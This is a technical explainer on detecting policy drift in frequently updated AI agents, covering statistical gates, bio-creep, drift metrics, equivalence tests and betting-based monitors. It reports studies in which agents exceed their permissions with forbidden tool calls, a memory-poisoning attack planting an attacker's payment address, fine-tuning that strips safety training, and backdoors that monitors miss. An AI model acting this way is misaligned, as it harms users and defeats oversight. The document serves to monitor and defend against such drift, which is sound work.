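When episodes are long, a few records have very large weights and nearly all the others contribute almost nothing. Old data are therefore useful for evaluating a new version if the update is small or the episodes are short, but nearly useless after a large change to an agent that takes many steps.

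For a rare violation, the largest possible weight matters more than the average. If no episode is more than W times as likely under the new version as under the old one, the new violation rate is at most W times the old rate. When asking rises from 20% to 22%, the largest weight is 1.1 per step. Over ten steps it is 2.6, so a bound of 0.1% for the old version becomes 0.26% for the new one. Over 50 steps it is 117, and the bound becomes 11.7%. If the new version takes an action that the old one never took, the old data contain nothing about it. Thomas and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is then too low. This is cautious for a reward but would be dangerous for a violation rate.

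Thomas and colleagues tested their procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The procedure found a safe improvement from 900 recorded episodes with their strictest bound, and from as few as 50 with an approximate bound based on resampling the data. In all variants, fewer than 0.6% of the policies it classified as safe were actually unsafe, well below the 5% allowed. "Safe" here means only that the average reward stays above the baseline, so a safe policy could still lead to rare disasters.

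Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and other colleagues introduced in 2019, apply the same test to constraints the user specifies. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes their first demonstration, in which they avoided policies that led to dangerously low blood sugar in simulated diabetes treatment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method to language models and computes an upper bound on unsafe behaviour from held-out data. *SNPL* (2025) checks several guardrail measures at once and returns the baseline policy if no candidate passes them all. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained.

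The original guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same, since old episodes are evidence about the future only if the future resembles them. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues extended the Seldonian approach to changing environments, again by searching for a candidate and then testing it. Any such extension must assume something about how the environment changes, because data from before an unforeseeable change cannot show what happens after it.

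### Many updates, one error budget

The error probability δ applies to each update separately. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of releasing at least one bad policy over k updates, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's pace, and then guarantees nothing.

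*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides one error budget, δ, among all the updates a system will ever test. For example, the kth test can have an error of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, so the developer does not need to know the number of tests in advance. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. To bound the violation rate at 1 in 1,000, the 1,752nd version would need about 17,900 clean trials, compared with 10,500 if the developer knew there would be 1,752 versions and divided the budget equally among them.

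Stricter tests also reject more good updates. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test limited to 512 comparisons accepted a useful update 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the level set for the tenth update. In their simulations, between 3% and 4% of runs accepted at least one update that had no benefit, and the shared budget reduced this to about 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved harmless updates with no effect, and the systems performed worse because they missed some improvements. A developer who mainly wants to avoid harm may do better to test for harm directly than to require proof of improvement for every update.

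But when each version is tested only for harm relative to the last one, the series can deteriorate even though every version is acceptably close to its predecessor. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon called this bio-creep in their 2021 work on medical software. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows how large the decline can be under a rule that accepts an update if the average score rises and no category of task loses more than 5 percentage points. Ten updates in a row can each take 5 points from the same category, leaving it 50 points lower although every update passed.

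One solution is to compare every version with the first one, or with the best score each category has reached. If the tolerance is η and every estimate is within ε of the true score, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below that reference, however many updates the system accepts. In simulations with strongly conflicting tasks, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs when each version was compared with the previous one, and in under 1% of runs when it was compared with a fixed reference.

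Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for six categories of mathematical task. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs at some point deployed instructions that had lost more than 20 points in one category. In one run, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. These losses had disappeared by the end of every run, so testing only the final version would have missed all 13, even though users would already have used the bad versions. When each category was compared with a fixed reference, none of 30 runs had such a loss. Comparing with the previous version also prevented it in all 15 runs, but those runs accepted only about four updates each, too few for small losses to add up.

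Fresh test tasks are the main expense. With six categories, 300 decisions and estimates within 5 points at 95% confidence, Hamm and Zhang's formula requires about 2,400 fresh tasks per category for each decision, or 713,000 per category for all 300. A developer can instead reuse one set of about 13,800 tasks per category if the system accepts at most ten updates and whatever proposes them receives only pass-or-fail results from the test. Reuse greatly reduces the number of tasks to write, but each decision then takes nearly six times as many runs.

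A gate of this kind protects only what it measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that accepted updates can raise a system's measured score in every round while its true score falls. The gate's estimates can also be too imprecise for safety rules. Estimates accurate to within 5 percentage points are good enough to protect a skill, but they cannot detect a violation rate that rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A safety rule that permits only a low violation rate therefore needs its own test, with enough trials to check that rate.

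## How is a change in policy measured?

A developer can measure drift between two versions of a policy by comparing their weights, the actions they take in the same situations, or the outcomes of those actions. These comparisons can give very different results for the same update.

Weights are the easiest to compare. The usual distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a network had only two weights, and an update moved them from 1.0 and 2.0 to 1.3 and 1.6, the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. This distance is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. *Moments Matter* (2026), a study of unstable training in reinforcement learning, points out that slight changes in weights can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour. The distance also leaves out anything the agent has stored in memory.

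### One update, measured several ways

Suppose the refund agent can either approve a refund or ask a person, and a safety rule forbids it from approving a refund that shows signs of fraud. An update changes how often it approves refunds.

| Situation | Share of requests | Old version approves | New version approves | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 80% | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.037 |
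| Large refund | 19% | 45% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Signs of fraud | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| All requests | 100% | 81% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.034 |

The disagreement rate is the share of situations in which the two versions' most likely actions differ. Here it is 19%, all from large refunds, where the chance of approval rose from just under half to just over half. Requests with signs of fraud do not add to the rate, because asking a person is still the most likely action.

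Total variation distance also counts changes that leave the most likely action in place. In a situation s it is

½ × Σ |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. For small refunds this is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.9| + |0.2 − 0.1|) = 0.10, so the update moved a tenth of the probability from one action to another. The distance is the same in all three situations, although the update made the agent more cautious with small refunds and made it break a rule when there were signs of fraud.

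KL divergence depends on the ratio of the probabilities:

Σ π_old(a|s) × ln(π_old(a|s)/π_new(a|s))

For small refunds, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. Swapping the old and new versions gives 0.044, so a tester has to state the direction. For requests with signs of fraud, the swapped divergence is infinite because the new version sometimes takes an action that the old one never took. That is a useful warning here, but the divergence would also be infinite if the new action were harmless. KL divergence adds up over the steps of an episode, so twenty steps that each contribute 0.034 give a total of 0.68. This makes it convenient for proofs about whole episodes.

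The safety rule concerns the violation rate, which rose from zero to 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. Measuring a rate this low takes thousands of requests. A more general outcome can mislead. The overall approval rate fell from 81% to 75%, which makes the agent look more cautious even though it now approves some requests that show signs of fraud. Comparing rewards can also miss a change in behaviour, because policies with similar rewards can fail in different ways, as Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

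Testers often can't obtain the probability of each action, because a language model's action is a piece of text, and two differently worded refusals are the same action for most purposes. Testers can instead give each run a score, such as the number of files a coding agent edits, and compare the two versions' distributions of scores. This can also hide changes. Suppose the old version edits one file in small tasks and nine in large ones, the new version does the reverse, and the two kinds of task are equally common. The two distributions are identical, even though the number of files edited differs by eight in every task. Comparing scores task by task avoids this.

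A large divergence does not necessarily mean that the update did damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models on new tasks such as mathematics and measured how far their scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence on the new task predicted the fall, with a fitted curve explaining 71% of the variation, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. The size of the weight change was not a consistent predictor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, which means a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Predicting which individual answers will get worse is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures based on changes in a model's probabilities and internal representations, and none worked reliably across updates.

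### The choice of situations decides the answer

To get one figure for a whole policy, a tester averages the drift over situations:

average drift = Σ d(s) × drift(s)

where d(s) is the weight given to situation s. Suppose an update changes the agent's action only in situations where a wrong action is dangerous, and these make up 1 in 10,000 of those it meets. If the weights follow real use, the average drift is 0.0001 × 100% = 0.01%. But in the dangerous situations, the violation rate may have gone from zero to 100%. A random set of 1,000 situations has only a 9.5% chance of including even one of them. If the tester instead takes half of the set from dangerous situations, the same update has an average drift of 50%.

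Both figures are correct. The 0.01% describes how much a typical user will notice, and the 50% depends mostly on how the tester built the test set. Reporting drift separately for each kind of situation is more informative than reporting either figure.

The measured drift also depends on which version's situations are used. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 decisions per trip, and an update makes it turn into a loading bay that it used to pass. On the old version's trips, the two versions disagree only at the turn, so the drift is 1%. On the new version's trips, the robot makes another 60 decisions inside the bay. If the old version would have chosen differently in half of those, the versions disagree on 31 of 160 decisions, so the drift is about 19%. Hussing and colleagues average over the states that all the policies they compare tend to visit, and a tester can similarly combine situations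 from both versions.

The measured change in policy depends on the agent's settings as well as the situations it is tested in. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small language model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and a copy only on correct advice. Both were asked questions such as whether they would accept more resources than their task needed. When three quarters of the first model's training advice was harmful, its share of acceptable answers was about 1 percentage point lower than the copy's if it reasoned before answering, and 30 points lower if reasoning was off. Operators often turn reasoning down to save time and money, so a test run with reasoning on could miss most of the drift that users would encounter.

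Averaging over kinds of behaviour can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them shifted clearly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias had halved while another was exactly the same.

### An unchanged policy can seem to drift

A policy that acts at random will sometimes choose differently when it meets the same situation twice. If it takes action a with probability p(a), two independent runs disagree with probability

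1 − Σ p(a)²

For small refunds, two runs of the old version of the refund agent on the same request produce different actions 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18% of the time. The table shows how often the two actions differ over all requests when a tester runs each request twice.

| Versions compared | Requests with different actions |
|---|---|
| Old and old | 23.8% |
| New and new | 35.2% |
| Old and new | 30.5% |

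Two actions sampled from the new version differ more often than one action from each version, because the new version's actions are more random. The tester therefore needs a baseline from each version. The two baselines average 29.5%, so only 1 percentage point of the 30.5% disagreement between versions is due to the difference between them. This excess differs from the total variation distance, which is still 0.10.

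The tester needs many runs of each situation to estimate the total variation distance. With only ten runs each, two identical copies of the old version would appear, on average, 0.10 apart on small refunds, which is as large as the real effect of the update. With 1,000 runs each, that average falls to about 0.01.

Recent work on language models includes baselines for how much an unchanged model varies between runs. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by giving two unchanged models the same prompts 20 or 30 times. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. In his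 own test, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

A baseline recorded months ago may be out of date even if the model's name is the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* used a hosted Claude model whose developer states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in a later configuration. AI judges can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator and found a strong effect in May but none in any of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. A tester can guard against such changes by rerunning the reference version alongside the new one and having the same judge score both sets of results at the same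 time.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured drift in agents that learned to play Atari video games. These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared the network before and after a single update and found that the action with the highest estimate had changed in about 10% of states. In one of the two agents they studied, each update used only 32 recorded steps of play.

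The researchers also asked more than 50 specialists, including three inventors of the DQN algorithm, how many updates it would take to change the best action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, and answers ranged from 1 to 1 million. Even after an agent's performance had levelled off, the best action kept changing in about 5% of states per update.

An agent that changes this fast switches its best action about a million times in each state over the 10 million updates of a typical training run. The first and last versions can differ in at most 100% of states, so this total doesn't measure the distance between them. The table shows how far apart the two versions can be when the agent has two possible actions in each state.

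| Situations that change at each update | Drift per update | Total changes per situation after 100 updates | Distance from the original after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10%, back and forth | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| A random 10% | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| A different 0.5% each time | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% |

An agent can therefore change a lot at each update yet stay close to the original. It can also drift far from the original through updates that each look negligible, as in bio-creep. At Composer's pace, 100 updates take about three weeks. Comparing every version with the original would reveal this drift, but it could miss changes in an agent that switches back and forth and may be unsafe in between.

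Much of the churn on Atari didn't lower the score, because many different policies are equally good. For example, a player can often reach the same place by going up and then left, or left and then up. Such a change can still be unsafe, since one of those routes may pass through an area that a rule forbids. If the reward doesn't include the rule, training won't favor the permitted route.

Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations for churn. It persisted when they gave the agents extra actions with duplicate effects, kept the training data fixed, or replaced the agents' shifting learning targets with the rewards actually received. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that the likely cause is noisy training combined with a network in which each update can affect every state.

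Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, worked out how an update spreads. They define churn as the average change in the network's outputs on situations outside the training batch. For a small update based on one training example, the change in the estimated value of an action in another situation is approximately

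α × k × δ

where α is the size of the training step, δ is the error on the training example, and k measures how strongly the two estimates depend on the same weights. With α = 0.1, k = 0.5 and δ = 2, the estimate rises by 0.1. If that action was rated only 0.05 below the best one, it becomes the new best action, although the agent learned nothing about that situation.

The effects can also build up over several updates. Changes in value estimates alter which actions the agent prefers, which alters the values it learns next, so errors from one update bias the next. Tang and Berseth penalized changes to the outputs on a second batch of situations, which reduced churn and improved learning in a range of games and simulated control tasks. Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps an agent explore by making it try different actions, but most of the churn in their experiments was unnecessary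 for this, because an agent kept most of the benefit when it acted on a copy of the network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates.

Churn may get worse in an agent that learns for a long time. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied agents that learn a series of tasks and gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. As this happens, the network's responses to different situations become more closely linked, and an update to one response changes the others more. A penalty on churn improved performance across 24 series of tasks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* instead gives the network a pathway that training cannot alter. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) waits longer before changing the policy that the agent is evaluating, so that the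 agent's value estimates can catch up. In one maze, the agent using this method found the best route, while a standard algorithm learned to avoid a room on that route.

These churn rates don't transfer directly to an agent like Composer, because they describe single training steps and a released version may include many. They also mostly come from agents that always take the action they rate highest, so a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can reverse a choice. Schaul and colleagues suggested that policies which output probabilities might change more smoothly, although one of their preliminary results pointed to high churn in some of those too.

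### Drift measures for language-model agents

Recent papers on language-model agents use the word "drift" for several different quantities. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed systems, define it in a way that fits policy drift. They sort an agent's responses into outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Drift is then the probability that consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request:

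D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 recorded requests through both versions. If 75 change from "pass to a person" to "authorise" and another 75 change the other way, the overall share of authorised requests stays the same, but D is 150/5,000 = 3%. The developer can then inspect those 150 requests.

Abbas and colleagues point out that a change is not necessarily a failure, and that D does not detect a change from one answer to another of the same type. A version that replaces correct answers with wrong ones of the same type can therefore have a D of zero. If outcomes are partly random, D needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same version. Because D compares consecutive versions, it can stay small while the agent moves far from the original version over many updates. The paper is a conceptual proposal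 and reports no measured drift rates.

The quantity that Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, call memory drift is the effect of a single harmful or misleading memory. In their example, an agent booking a flight retrieves a memory containing an attacker's payment address. To measure the memory's effect, they return the agent to the same point in the task and run it twice, once with the memory intact and once with the suspicious part removed. They then check four things:

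- whether the agent's next action changes
- whether an attack that had succeeded now fails
- whether a policy violation disappears
- whether a task that had failed now succeeds

Pan and colleagues repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result for each question. This directly measures how much one memory changes the policy, but testing every memory this way would be too slow during use, so they trained a model to predict the results before the agent acts. When they allowed it to flag 10% of harmless memories by mistake, it caught between 48% and 73% of harmful ones, depending on the benchmark and the agent. The best general-purpose language model they tried caught between 33% and 56%.

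Most alarms would still be false if harmful memories were rare. In one test, 4.1% of memories were harmful and the detector caught 55% of them. It would correctly flag about 2.3% of all memories and wrongly flag 9.6%, so about four in five flagged memories would be harmless. Changing one memory at a time can also miss duplicates. If two memories contain the same false payment address, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear harmless.

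*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the information it needs but also searches a manager's mailbox. The benchmark has 648 tasks, each designed to offer a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. The drift rate is the share of runs with at least one forbidden tool call.

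Across 25,207 runs of 13 models, the more capable models generally had higher drift rates, and the most capable had rates between 43% and 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs but exceeded its permissions in 57%, and 40% of its runs succeeded while staying within bounds. Llama 4 Maverick had a drift rate of 3% but completed 27% of its runs, so its low rate may mostly reflect how little it did. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without a forbidden call, so the violations were usually avoidable.

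These figures are violation rates rather than measures of policy drift, because they do not compare two versions of an agent. An agent with fixed weights and no memory could keep a "drift rate" of 57% indefinitely. The tasks are designed to tempt agents into violations, and Cao and colleagues do not present the rates as estimates for ordinary use. Running the same tasks on an agent before and after an update would measure how the update changes its violation rate under temptation.

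Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and the index is a weighted average of four groups of three:

| Group | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Order of tool calls |
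| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement on decisions |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | How often people have to intervene |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. According to the paper, drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. All of its results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift.

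The weights also make the index poor at detecting safety problems. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, still above the threshold. People could intervene far more often, and the agents could make entirely new kinds of errors, without the index indicating any drift.

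## What evidence supports a claim that a policy has not drifted?

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that they are the same, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. Suppose the refund agent's old version commits 3 violations in 300 trials and its new version commits 6 in 300. If both had the same violation rate, the new version would still commit at least 6 of the 9 violations 25% of the time, so the difference is not significant by a conventional test. But the data are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rise of up to 2.6 percentage points in the violation rate.

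Conventional tests are still useful for detecting harm. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, run both versions of a model on the same tasks and count only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to fail any one of these tasks. If the new version fails 62 out of 100 such tasks, it is probably worse, because equally good versions would produce a result that bad only about 1% of the time. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute falls in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real damage. But if the new version fails 7 out of 10 such tasks, the result is weak evidence either way, because equally good versions would produce one that bad about 17% of the time.

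### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test assumes that two versions differ by at least a margin m unless the data rule that out. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "Equivalence must be demonstrated." The test usually consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks that the new version's rate is less than m above the old version's, and the other checks that it is less than m below it. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. With few trials, the interval is too wide to pass, so a developer who wants to claim equivalence has to run more.

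A claim that an update did not make an agent less safe needs only half of this, since a fall in the violation rate is welcome. The one-sided version is a non-inferiority test. If both versions have a violation rate of p, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

As in Kalra and Paddock's formula, 1.645 sets a 5% error rate and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of passing, in this case for a new version that is as safe as the old one. With p = 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is 6.18 × 0.0198/0.000025, or about 4,900 trials per version. If the old version commits 49 violations in its 4,900 trials, the new one passes with 56 or fewer.

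| Violation rate of both versions | Margin in percentage points | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 19,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 49,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 495,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The figures in the table are for an update that changed nothing. If the update raised the true rate from 1% to 1.25%, which is within the half-point margin, an 80% chance of passing would require about 22,000 trials per version.

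A developer who cares more about staying below a fixed limit than about comparing the new version with the old one can test the new version alone. Showing that an agent with a violation rate of 1% is below a limit of 1.5% takes about 3,200 trials, while the comparison takes 9,800 across both versions.

Running both versions on the same tasks, called pairing, can also reduce the number of trials needed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula with the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ. If the refund agent's two versions mostly break the rule on the same requests, and their results differ on only 0.5% of all requests, the number of requests needed falls from 4,900 to about 1,240. Singh compared language models with compressed copies that take less memory to run. Over 1,707 comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions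 needed by a factor of about four.

However, Singh's sample sizes are too small for a two-sided test. Singh uses 0.842 for this test as well, but two identical versions can fail on either side, so their chance of passing is 60% rather than the stated 80%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and increases the sample sizes by about 38%. For the refund agent, a two-sided test with a half-point margin would need about 6,800 trials per version without pairing.

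An equivalence test checks only the quantity it compares, so it can miss opposite changes that cancel out. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the model and its copy had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

### Who sets the margin?

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Without one, "equivalent" has no definite meaning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data would support, and notes that this is weaker than passing a test with a margin chosen beforehand. One comparison supported only a margin of 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

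Researchers who set a margin in advance usually justify it by comparing it with other differences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points for a group of eight similar models because the next group was 30 to 48 points away, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. That approach is sensible for ranking models, but the margin for a safety rule should depend on how much harm the extra violations would do. For a refund agent that handles 300 requests a day, a rise of half a percentage point in the violation rate means about 550 extra violations a year.

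A wide margin benefits the developer by making the test cheaper and easier to pass, so someone else should at least approve the margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a similar scheme proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. The manufacturer writes the rules for accepting its own updates. Once the regulator approves those rules, the manufacturer can release updates without further review.

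Even an approved margin does not prevent bio-creep if each update is compared only with the last approved version. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, this rule let two measures of accuracy fall well below their starting levels, although every step was within the margin. Comparing each update with every previously approved version prevented the decline. In another simulation, the software improved and then got worse. Comparing updates only with the first version did badly there, because an update could lose all the earlier gains and still pass.

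The same thing can happen to a violation rate. With 4,900 trials per version and a margin of half a percentage point, an update that raises the rate from 1% to 1.1% passes 62% of the time. Ten accepted updates of that size would double the rate to 2%, which would take about two days at one update every five hours. A test comparing the tenth update with the original version would almost certainly reject it.

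### Repeated checks and false alarms

If a developer tests an unchanging agent for drift on fresh data every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Repeating an equivalence test makes it more likely that a version that has drifted will pass at least once.

Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests fixes this, but each test still leaves out the data from earlier weeks. An anytime-valid test accumulates evidence from every trial, and its limit on the false alarm rate holds however often the developer checks the results and whenever they stop.

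One way to build such a test is to treat it as a betting game. To monitor whether the refund agent's violation rate has risen above 1 in 1,000, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Take as the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.
2. Start with an imaginary $1 and bet that the rate is 2 in 1,000.
3. After each violation, multiply the money by 0.002/0.001 = 2. After each clean trial, multiply it by 0.998/0.999, which is a loss of about 0.1%.
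4. Raise the alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1, so the game is fair. At lower rates the bettor loses money on average. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that large winnings count as evidence against the null hypothesis because nobody can expect a profit if it is true. After 3,000 trials with three violations, the number expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the bettor has $0.40. With nine violations the bettor has $25.60, and the alarm will have gone off.

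The $20 threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a bettor in a fair or losing game ever multiplies the starting money by a given factor. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20, and let q be the chance of getting there. The bettor's average final amount is then at least 20q. No stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable, so this average is at most $1, and q is at most 1/20, or 5%. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold would be $100. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single check at a fixed time.

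Statisticians call the running total an e-process if its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, this must hold for each of them, as it does here for every rate up to 1 in 1,000.

### A betting test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this approach to compare a current model with a reference version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε. After each prompt, the tester multiplies the money by a betting score:

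(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the reference version's answer and the current version's answer. The function φ is a neural network trained only on earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the reference version. Its values stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the money never becomes negative. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of this kind could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the top line averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bettor cannot expect a profit.

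Suppose ε is 0.0038 and the network gives 0.3 to the reference version's score and 0.1 to the current version's. Then the money grows by a factor of 1.2/1.0038, or about 1.195. Seventeen such results in a row would take it past $20.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They tested each altered version 48 times for changes in toxicity, using up to 2,000 samples per test. For Llama 3, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the versions closest to the original. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect, and hundreds of prompts were often enough.

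In tests comparing each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But there were only 24 tests per model, and even zero false alarms in 24 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The main support for the 5% limit is therefore Ville's inequality, not the experiment.

They next trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary language tasks, which made it more toxic. They tried tolerances from 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings produced, to 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less often. At the strictest tolerances, the test detected all five models every time. It detected a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's true distance from the original. For one model, the test gave 3 false alarms in 24 repeats at two of the tolerances. A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would give three or more about 12%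 of the time, so this may have been chance.

Training on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes raised toxicity the most, more than training the model to refuse less often did. A developer therefore cannot rely on an update's purpose to predict its side effects.

In a separate experiment, the test compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model and detected the difference in nearly all runs after about 100 samples. The test therefore flags improvements as well as damage. It can also miss rare, isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase triggers, and changes that the scoring program does not measure.

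An alarm is evidence that the distance exceeds ε, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the distance is within ε, because the test may not have run for long enough. To support a claim of no drift, the bettor has to bet against the hypothesis that the distance exceeds ε.

This is easy to do for a violation rate. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 2 in 1,000, and the developer bets that it is 1 in 1,000. Each clean trial then multiplies the money by 0.999/0.998, and each violation halves it. If the money reaches $20, the developer can reject the null hypothesis and stop. This takes about 3,000 trials with no violations, or about 9,700 on average if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

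But if the agent keeps changing during the test, reaching $20 shows only that the rate was below 2 in 1,000 in at least some of the trials, and those may all have come from earlier versions. An alarm about a rise in the rate is still useful, because it shows that the rate exceeded its limit at some point, but a certificate of no drift may already be out of date.

### How long before anyone notices?

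If the violation rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the logarithm of the bettor's money rises on average by

0.002 × ln(0.002/0.001) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) = 0.000387

per trial, which is the KL divergence between the new rate and the old one. To reach $20, the logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 7,700 trials on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that this is a lower limit. Any test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, and is certain to detect the change eventually, needs at least ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence on average.

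The table applies this limit to the refund agent, with 300 requests a day, a 5% false alarm rate and an update every five hours. It assumes that the rate stays at its new level from one update to the next.

| Violations per 1,000 trials after the change | Trials before the alarm | Time | Versions released in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27,700 | 3 months | 442 |
| 2 | 7,700 | 26 days | 124 |
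| 5 | 740 | 2.5 days | 12 |
| 10 | 210 | 17 hours | 3 |

If only one version has the doubled rate, the developer will probably have replaced it long before the test can detect the increase. The delay matters less for a product with heavy traffic, such as Cursor Tab, which would receive 7,700 requests in under two seconds.

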